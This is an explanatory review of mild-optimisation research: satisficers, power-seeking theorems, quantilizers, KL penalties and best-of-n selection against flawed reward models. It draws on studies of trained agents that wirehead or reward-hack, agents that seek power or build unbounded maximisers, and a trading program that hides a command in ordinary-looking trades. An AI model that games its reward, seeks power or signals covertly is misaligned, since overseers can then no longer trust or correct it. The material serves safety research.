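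A threshold on the probability of success removes the incentive. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing ten paperclips can stop at 95%. It will also reject the gamble with the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. But as *Mild optimization* points out, a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes, even if it uses up a planet. The threshold gives the agent no reason to choose or avoid such a plan.

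### Satisficers in the power-seeking theorems

In 2021 Alexander Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power even if they never rewrite themselves. Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, so staying alive usually preserves it. Turner and Tadepalli formalised the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their satisficer chooses with equal probability among all the options that reach its threshold.

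Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three possible endings. The player dies at once, or survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can go to these endings in six ways. With a threshold of 3, the agent's chance of surviving is:

| Utility of dying | Ways to assign the other two | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
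| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% |

On average, the satisficer and the maximiser both survive two thirds of the time, as would a program that ignored the utilities and picked an ending at random. Any rule that always picks an ending, based only on the utilities, gives this average because each ending has each utility equally often and two of the three endings require survival.

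Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose the set of outcomes that require power contains n copies of the set that don't, meaning that relabelling outcomes can turn the smaller set into n different parts of the larger one. Then the ways of reassigning an agent's utilities that make a powerful outcome more likely than a powerless one outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one. This count excludes ties, which matters for the satisficer because it is equally likely to live or die in four of the six cases. The theorem covers agents that maximise utility, minimise it, satisfice, or choose in any other way that depends only on expected utility.

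The result holds without self-modification or an unlimited supply of options, but it requires the set of options to be finite and the relabelling to leave the full set unchanged. The agent must also be able to bring about the outcome it selects. Turner and Tadepalli compare such an agent to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. They do not see how to apply their theorem to settings with infinitely many states and incomplete information, which are probably close to what an agent faces in the real world.

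The choice must also depend only on expected utility. Simon's satisficer breaks this condition because its choice depends on the order in which it examines the options. If a Pac-Man program considered dying first and took the first acceptable ending, it would die in four of the six cases. Similarly, an agent that always considered switching itself off first would do so whenever that was good enough. The theorem covers quantilizers only if their base distribution gives every option the same probability, and a distribution based on a record of human behaviour would not.

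Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to a theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents. These objections mostly apply to satisficers as well. The first is that keeping one's options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. For example, Thorstad finds money useful for many goals but would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too.

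The second objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. Dreamland contains more possible futures than the rest of the environment, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there. Designers could then easily make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, then counting states is of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

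If Dreamland has 98 acceptable endings and the rest of the world has two, the random satisficer goes to Dreamland 98% of the time, even if it values all 100 endings equally. Its behaviour therefore depends on how finely somebody has divided the options. A maximiser that strictly prefers one of the other two endings would not go there, however many endings Dreamland had.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the utilities it has, and the many ways of shuffling them may have nothing to do with how it got them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Their upbringing made the reverse very unlikely, so they didn't avoid it by luck, and Thorstad expects training to do something similar for an intelligent AI. As evidence that language models understand such values, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer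 that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

The third objection is a good one, because the theorem does not model training. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since METR found models that disavowed the kind of exploit they had used. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world. The theorem does establish that choosing at random among good-enough outcomes gives no protection against power-seeking when most of those outcomes require power.

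### Which objections apply to which design

| Objection | Threshold agent | Capped agent | Halting agent | What the objection needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes an uncapped maximiser | Allowed, occasionally necessary | No gain | Only if it values more than the threshold | Self-modification |
| It builds a separate maximiser | Allowed | Yes, if this makes success likelier | Allowed, and the helper may outlast the halt | The ability to build other agents |
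| Its choice among acceptable actions is undefined | Yes | Only in exact ties | Depends on how it pursues the goal | Neither self-modification nor unlimited options |
| It never stops checking | Allowed, not necessary | Yes | Not if a fixed level of confidence is enough | Unlimited options |
| It seeks power under most utility functions | Yes, if it chooses at random | Yes | Yes, if it picks outcomes by expected utility | Neither, but the outcomes must be symmetrical |

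An agent designed to halt once it has nine paperclips could still become a maximiser. If it maximises the expected number of paperclips until then, it can foresee that halting will prevent it from making a tenth, so it has a reason to remove the halt before it reaches nine. An agent that values only reaching nine has no such reason. The designer therefore has to limit what the agent values as well as when it stops.

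A program with a fixed list of actions and no access to its own code avoids several of these problems. A courier that can only choose among 50 approved routes cannot rewrite itself, build a helper or keep finding new ways to become more certain. Which acceptable route it will choose is still undefined, but this does little harm if all 50 are safe. The objections are most serious for an agent that can write software, hire people and spend money, as many language-model agents can.

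### Do trained models stop when they have enough?

These arguments assume an agent with a utility function that its designer can cap. Developers of language models and other trained systems instead set rewards, which shape behaviour indirectly. Capping the reward does not necessarily produce an agent that aims only for good enough.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests a kind of capped reward that resembles relief from hunger. The agent earns reward by lowering an internal drive and loses reward when the drive rises. If the drive goes from 10 to 7 and then to 2, the agent earns 3 + 5 = 8. The total for an episode equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent that starts at 10 can earn at most 10. Earlier researchers had proposed such rewards as safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

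In more than one of the experimental tasks, agents trained with a standard method still learned to wirehead, which means producing the satisfaction signal directly without doing the task it was meant to reward. The cap limits how much reward an agent can collect, but an agent that tampers with its hunger gauge can collect the full amount without finding any food.

There is less evidence of endless checking. Language models do re-check answers that are already right, as Huang and colleagues found, but then they stop. In February 2026, participants in an online forum disagreed about what this implies. One view was that current models behave like satisficers and show no sign of trying to remove every doubt, so open-ended goals would have to come from somewhere else, such as training on tasks that have no natural end or rewarding a running total with no penalty for time.

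Others replied that current models may stop because they lose track of long tasks, in which case more capable models with the same values might carry on. This explanation has become harder to test because agents have become better at long tasks while developers have also trained them to keep working. The control software matters too, since the Meta-Reasoning Agent kept working on tasks that simpler control software ended early. Another reply was that people will deliberately ask for open-ended work, such as making a company as successful as possible, where "enough" has no obvious meaning.

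## Can a limit on optimisation give a safety guarantee?

A limit on optimisation can give a safety guarantee if it restricts how far an agent's choices depart from a reference behaviour that is already acceptably safe. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2015) is the clearest example. For a single decision, its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the reference behaviour's, and the designer chooses the multiple. The guarantee offers little protection if the reference behaviour is dangerous, and it can become useless over a long series of separate decisions.

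### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has a base distribution, a proxy objective and a number q between 0 and 1. It chooses an action as follows:

1. It ranks the possible actions by their expected score on the proxy objective.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities under the base distribution add up to q. If the last action would take the total above q, it keeps only the part that fits.
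3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

Suppose the base distribution is what human couriers do, and the proxy objective counts only minutes:

| Method | Minutes | Human couriers | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park path, then throw the parcel over the fence | 19 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Park path | 20 | 4.99% | 49.9% |
| Back streets | 25 | 25% | 50% |
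| Avenue | 30 | 70% | 0% |

The top tenth contains all the throws, all the other trips through the park and a fifth of the trips through the back streets. The quantilizer takes 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 28.2 for the human couriers. A maximiser would throw the parcel every time. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the couriers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that couriers sometimes take.

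### Why the harm stays within a factor of 1/q

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Step 2 keeps at most D(a), and step 3 divides by q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) at least zero for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

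The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. If human couriers cause a disaster on 1 trip in 10,000, a quantilizer causes one on at most 1 trip in 1,000 when q = 0.1, and at most 1 in 100 when q = 0.01.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, because the proof works for any non-negative c. It also covers the worst case, in which the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest, as it does with the throw. Faster hardware doesn't weaken the bound. A quantilizer with more computing time may rank the actions more accurately, but no ranking can make an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

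*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, calls quantilization a formal version of satisficing, but the two limit different things. The satisficing courier might report a false gas leak, whereas a quantilizer will hardly ever do so if hardly any human courier does. However, a quantilizer has no target score and will take an extremely fast route if enough couriers use it.

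### The best rule with this protection

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same protection gets a higher expected score on the proxy. A rule that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base level for every possible kind of harm must keep each action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. Otherwise, a harm caused by that action alone would break the limit. For example, a courier that always took the park path without throwing the parcel would make that choice 20 times as often as people do. If the path had a hidden danger, the expected harm from it would also be 20 times as high.

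Every action therefore has a maximum probability. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible within these limits by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one. A designer who wants a better result needs either more information, such as which harms are likely, or a person who can veto a plan.

The designer also has to choose q. Suppose each thrown parcel harms its owner as much as a delay of 5,000 minutes:

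| q | Average minutes | Chance of a throw | Expected harm, in minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 28.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 28.7 |
| 0.3 | 24.2 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 70.0 |

The best value of q here is 0.3. If a throw were ten times as harmful, imitation would be best. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than average, because the agent can then gain a lot without a small q.

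*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this parameter as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, but also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An owner who looked only at delivery times would keep lowering q. At q = 0.01, the owner would still have a 60% chance of seeing no thrown parcel in the first 50 deliveries, but at q = 0.0001 the courier would throw every parcel.

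### When unmodelled effects can also help

The proof assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. Carey splits an action's true value into its proxy score and an unmodelled part, and assumes the unmodelled part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If this part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

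If the unmodelled part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.1, a possible hidden benefit worth one minute lowers the guaranteed result by nine minutes. The guarantee falls because hidden benefits in the base distribution may be offsetting larger harms, and the quantilizer may discard the actions that bring those benefits.

The best strategy depends on which unmodelled effects are possible:

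| Possible unmodelled effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited harms | Quantilizing, with imitation as the case q = 1 |
| Unlimited benefits, limited harms | Imitating or maximising, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited benefits and harms | Imitating exactly |

In the last case, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose each trip through the back streets causes 28 minutes of hidden harm and each trip down the avenue brings 10 minutes of hidden benefit. For human couriers these cancel out on average, since 0.25 × 28 = 0.7 × 10. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the back streets half the time and never takes the avenue, so it causes an average of 14 minutes of hidden harm. If both effects were a thousand times as large, they would still cancel out for the couriers, but the quantilizer's average harm would be 14,000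 minutes. Any strategy that differs from the base distribution takes some action more often and another less often, so hidden effects can be chosen in the same way to make it do arbitrarily badly.

For a narrow job like delivering parcels, it may be reasonable to assume that hidden benefits are small. That assumption is less reasonable for an agent that runs a company, where an ordinary decision can turn out very well or very badly. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. One reply is that people who see a benefit disappear can switch the quantilizer off and add the benefit to its objective. This works only if somebody notices the loss and it is reversible.

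### Three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard tasks, each with a flawed proxy. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the top fraction q of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy score, for several values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

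| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy objective | True objective | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Be as far to the right as possible | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Lean forward at the ankle | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

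The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the protection there came from imitating people rather than from selecting among the imitated actions.

Hopper suited quantilization because people who leaned further forward also tended to move better, so the proxy picked out good demonstrations. In theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task where the unmodelled part could never be positive. But the theorem describes an ideal quantilizer, while the networks learned from limited examples. The top 1% of demonstrations is 38 attempts in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball, where lowering q didn't clearly raise even the proxy score. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem,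 but it shows that keeping only the best demonstrations can leave too few to learn from.

The forum index GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. These experiments give little reason to disagree.

### Finding a safe base distribution

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so somebody has to know that this harm is low. Records of human behaviour give limited evidence about rare disasters. If an owner records 1,000 trips without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to 3%. Showing that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips without a disaster.

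Designers could instead train a model to imitate people and use its predictions as the base distribution. The bound is then relative to those predictions, which may differ from what people do. If couriers throw 1 parcel in 10,000 but an uncertain model assigns a probability of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may throw up to 10% of parcels, a thousand times the human rate.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses this problem for agents that are penalised for departing from a learned imitator. A Bayesian imitator, which averages over many possible models of the person, assigns some probability to strange actions that it can't confidently rule out, and an optimiser can exploit them. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. With high probability, this restricts the agent at least as strongly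 as the person's true behaviour would. The paper describes an ordinary imitator as implementing "don't do anything I would never do", qualified by "that you know", and a pessimistic one as implementing "Don't do anything I *might* never do".

Pessimism can leave the agent unable to act without help. If one plausible model predicts that the courier always turns left and another that the courier always turns right, both turns get a probability of zero, so the agent has to ask for help.

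If a very accurate imitator predicts with near certainty that a courier will take the avenue, a quantilizer with any moderate q will take it too, and gain nothing over imitation. Designers could widen the distribution by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the courier sees the options. They would have to check that these details don't matter, because even a slightly colder room, which is irrelevant to most decisions, can affect whether to wear a coat.

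Human behaviour is not the only possible base. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that can move among N states and stay in any of them. Up to m states report a false reward. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose reported reward is above a threshold. With the right threshold, its average true reward is at least

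(1 − √(m/N))²,

on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. The threshold is then 0.968, and at least 32 states meet it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its guaranteed average reward is about 0.94, whereas a maximiser may stay in the corrupt state forever. The result requires plenty of states with high true rewards. If only a few states are good, a single corrupt state may make up a large share of those above the threshold.

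### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that makes n separate decisions can raise the probability of a particular sequence of actions by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ, or 1/q for each decision. For a hundred decisions at q = 0.1, the factor is 10¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the bound to give any useful protection.

The factors don't multiply if the harms of separate decisions add up. If human couriers cause a disaster on 1 trip in 10,000, their chance of causing at least one disaster over 100 trips is about 1%. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, that chance is at most about 10%.

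But harm can also come from a combination of decisions. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin toss. With q = 0.5, it can make either choice certain, because that only doubles the choice's base probability. In 20 minutes it can produce a sequence that coin tosses would produce about once in a million attempts. If another computer treats that sequence as a command, the program has sent the command through trades that each look ordinary.

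An obvious remedy is to treat the whole plan as one action and quantilize once. The bound is then 1/q for the entire plan, including harms that come from combinations of steps. The agent gives up some performance in return. Suppose it has two tasks, and its score on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 under the base distribution:

| Method | Average total score | Largest increase in expected harm |
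|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.00 | none |
| Top eighth of pairs of actions | 1.67 | 8 times |
| Top eighth for each task separately | 1.88 | 64 times |

For a long plan, a designer might accept a much smaller q. With q at one in a million, the agent would choose roughly the best plan that a person would make in a million attempts. A disaster caused by one in a billion human plans would then have at most a one in a thousand chance of happening. To choose such a plan, the agent may have to generate and evaluate about a million complete plans, each specifying how to respond to events along the way. People rarely leave enough records of long projects to provide a base distribution for such plans.

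Sampling whole plans can also fail if the base distribution isn't known to be safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that many different plans may get their reward from the same corrupt state. If a thousand routes near the top of the ranking all end with a thrown parcel, picking among them at random doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues' general agent therefore groups plans by the states that supply their reward. They present it for theoretical purposes only, because it must first estimate the value of every fixed policy.

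As a middle course, the designer can limit how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy would. This suits harms that depend only on which states the agent visits and that add up over time. An efficient algorithm can find the best policy within the limit if the environment is fully known and has finitely many states. The limit still misses a harmful pattern like the sequence of trades, unless the description of a state includes enough of the past to reveal it.

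*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) bounds the expected cost of a whole run by another method. The agent has a trusted policy to fall back on and a budget for expected cost. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the trusted policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the trusted policy for the rest of the run. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, it may take an action if the estimate is 3 but not if it is 5. With high probability, the expected cost of the run stays within the budget, however many steps it has. But the bound covers only costs that the agent can model, whereas a quantilizer's bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

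### A maximiser with few bits of choice

Some critics object that a quantilizer is little more than a maximiser with few options. Best-of-n sampling, with n at about 1/q, gives much the same result. Selecting one of 1/q options takes log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q at one in a million. On this view, quantilizing is roughly equivalent to limiting how much information an AI can output, an older proposal that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

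The comparison is fair, but the danger depends on what the bits select from. If the base distribution is random computer code, about one string in a million begins with any given 20-bit program, so 20 bits of selection are enough to run the most harmful program of that length. With human plans as the base, the same 20 bits select one human plan out of a million. Random behaviour is also an impractical base, because nearly all random motor commands just make a robot twitch, and a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to make it do anything useful.

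A quantilizer might also build an agent that has no limit on its optimisation. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates new agents. In its announcement, MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. If one courier in a million would build a maximiser, a quantilizer that imitates couriers with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of building one at each decision. This argument is weaker for an AI that imitates programmers, because they write optimisation software as part of their ordinary work.

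## Does weaker optimisation reduce reward hacking in trained models?

Weaker optimisation reduces reward hacking in many trained models, but it gives up some of the benefit of optimising. The best strength depends on the task. In some experiments, a moderate strength works best. In others, the proxy is so poor that any optimising for it does harm, or so good that full strength works best.

### A charge for leaving the default

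A theory of bounded rationality contains the formula that developers now use to restrain language models during training. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe an agent that starts with a default way of choosing and incurs a penalty for changing it. They compare this to pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box, which takes more work the smaller that part is. If an option has default probability p, the penalty for making it certain is (1/β) × log(1/p), where β sets the penalty's scale. The logarithm follows from a few conditions, including that a change made in two stages must carry the same total penalty as the same change made all at once.

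If p₀(x) is the default probability of option x and U(x) its utility, the agent chooses new probabilities p(x) that maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) × KL(p‖p₀).

KL(p‖p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)). It is zero if the agent keeps its default and grows as the agent concentrates on options that were rare. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β increases it approaches a maximiser.

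For the courier, let the default be what human couriers do and the utility be minus the number of minutes:

| Method | Minutes | β = 0 (human couriers) | β = 0.2 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park path, then throw the parcel over the fence | 19 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 97.8% |
| Park path | 20 | 4.99% | 21.1% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| Back streets | 25 | 25% | 38.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Avenue | 30 | 70% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |

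At β = 0.2 the courier saves about two minutes per trip and throws 1 parcel in 2,000, but at β = 10 it throws nearly all of them.

Ortega and Braun interpret the penalty as the cost of processing information. It does not limit computing time, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) left the penalty's relation to running time and memory for future research. In practice, the penalty acts as a soft limit on selection.

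Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning language models, uses the same formula. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Training then raises the score that the reward model gives the language model's answers, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The score replaces utility in the formula, and the earlier model is the default.

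### Best-of-n: quality rises, then falls

Best-of-n sampling, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, has a similar effect without any training. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, because an answer with probability p has at most an np chance of appearing among n draws, and the program can only return an answer it has drawn. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

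To see how the proxy can mislead this procedure, suppose it gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally common. The score equals the answer's true value except in the top 5%, where the answers are worthless:

| n | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

With 64 draws there is a 96% chance that at least one answer comes from the worthless 5%, and that answer wins.

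Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the early measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against the proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used the same design. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were much smaller and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were corrupted. The true reward rose and then fell as n increased in some runs. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was to ignore it and return a random answer.

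They also tested soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every draw is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In a controlled test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5%. From around 50 draws, soft best-of-n with the best λ then achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

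Neither method exactly solves the KL formula, because calculating Z would require summing over every text the model could write. Khalaf and colleagues found a close substitute, which is best-of-n with n set to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence exceeds that of the exact solution with the same average score by at most 0.007. Results for best-of-n are therefore a reasonable guide to what a KL penalty does when training works perfectly.

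### Choosing at random from the top answers

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, asked when best-of-n is the best available way to select an answer. They judged methods by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base model. If the reward model puts a share ε of pairs of base-model answers in the wrong order, the win rate it gives best-of-n can differ from the true one by at most nε. If ε is 0.1% and n is 10, the difference is at most one percentage point. If ε is 3%, the bound is uninformative once n exceeds 33, because it is then more than 100 percentage points.

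If n is too small, good answers that are rare under the base model may never turn up. Sriraman and Block prove that if n balances this risk against the risk of a large n, no other method that draws and scores answers can guarantee a much better win rate.

Best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large, so they add a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely as under the base model. The best policy then chooses at random from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the program draws N answers and picks one at random from the highest-scoring N/M. In the example with the worthless 5%, M = 4 gives an average true value of about 0.68, and drawing more answers does not lower it. M still needs tuning, because with M = 20 every selected answer would be worthless.

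Audrey Huang and colleagues had judged best-of-n less favourably in 2025. They compared methods by average true reward and proved that best-of-n can do worse than a method with a chi-squared penalty, which weighs large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. Sriraman and Block point out that the proof relies on rare answers with extreme rewards, which barely affect the win rate. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either giving higher quality or needing fewer samples.

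Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot because people find it easier to compare answers than to score them. But it is a poor measure of safety, because an answer that helps someone cause a disaster counts as one lost comparison, the same as an answer with a clumsy sentence. The average score matters more for rare, serious harm, and the older result still holds for that measure.

### Robots that choose among several actions

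In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n to choose the movements of a simulated robot arm. A model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short sequences at each decision. A second simulator, the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers put known errors into the verifier, either by misplacing objects or by making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

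Across 60 test cases, increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 49.8%. Selection therefore helped on average, but there were large reversals in some tasks. In one group that involved simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because they showed the effect clearly, so these examples do not indicate how common it is.

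More proposals also gave the verifier more chances to mistake an unsafe movement for a safe one. In one analysis, the robot could choose only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. When objects were misplaced, the number of chosen movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. A filter that relies on the same faulty predictions cannot catch these movements.

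Soft selection helped a little. The table compares the best of four settings with ordinary best-of-75:

| Verifier's error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

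The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selecting. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a gap of four points could be partly due to chance, especially because these are the best of four settings. The best setting also differed between types of error, and a designer would not normally know which type the verifier makes.

### When a planner should not search at all

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that start from a policy copied from recorded behaviour and try to improve on it by planning. At every step the planner generates 256 variations on the copied plan, scores them with a learned reward model and executes a weighted average. In a hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plan. The table shows the true return, which the planner could not see:

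| Task and labels | Copied policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd-sourced labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd-sourced labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

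A hard search beat the copied policy on every task except hopping when it used perfect scores, but with learned scores it did worse on all five. The human labels for the drawer task gave the worst result, although the reward model trained on them predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy. The arm pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Much of the problem came from 55 pairs of clips that the labeller could not tell apart. The planner compares nearly identical plans, so it depends on the reward model judging such similar cases correctly.

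Bakshi and Bose derive a condition for when searching is worthwhile. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the planner's proposals. An error that affects all proposals equally does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged. Let s measure how far the planner moves from choosing evenly among its proposals. The true gain can then differ from the predicted gain by at most σ × s. If the planner chooses evenly among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). (Its square is the chi-squared divergence.)

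Suppose a courier's planner scores 256 routes. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The top route looks about 8.5 minutes faster than average, but s is 16, so in the worst case it is 23.5 minutes slower than average. If the planner instead chooses at random from the best 128 routes, the predicted gain is 2.4 minutes and s is 1, so the average gain is at least 0.4 minutes even in the worst case.

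If the errors vary as much as the scores, no amount of search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should use its proposals unchanged. This happens when the learned scores have no positive correlation with the true ones across those proposals. Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide to this correlation. One reward model for the drawer was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ones.

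A designer can estimate the correlation by having someone rank pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the reward model ranks a share c of the pairs the same way, the estimate is sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0 when c is 50% and 0.71 when c is 75%. Bakshi and Bose used 100 such pairs to set the strength of the search, and the robot then succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. With the human labels for the drawer task, this rule always turned the search off.

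This was the safest of the fixes they tried, but on the drawer and plate tasks it still scored below the copied policy running without a planner. It improved results on the hopping task, but lost some of the benefit of a hard search on a window-opening task where that search would have worked. Their 100 rankings also came from the true returns, which a real robot would not have. In a test with rankings made by eye, the reward model had learned from one researcher's labels. When that researcher also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them. The original labeller may miss mistakes that the model learned from their labels.

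### Errors that a KL penalty misses

A KL penalty gives little protection against an error that is rare and very large. Suppose a faulty clock subtracts 1,000 minutes from deliveries made by an odd method that one human courier in a million uses. A robot that chooses this method 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as people do, improves its average score by about 10 minutes. It uses the method 10,000 times as often as people do, but its KL divergence from human behaviour is only 0.08. Best-of-2 sampling has a larger divergence, 0.19, but can at most double the method's probability.

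The difference arises because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the change in probability. Chi-squared divergence squares the change instead:

χ²(p‖p₀) = Σ p₀(x) × (p(x)/p₀(x) − 1)².

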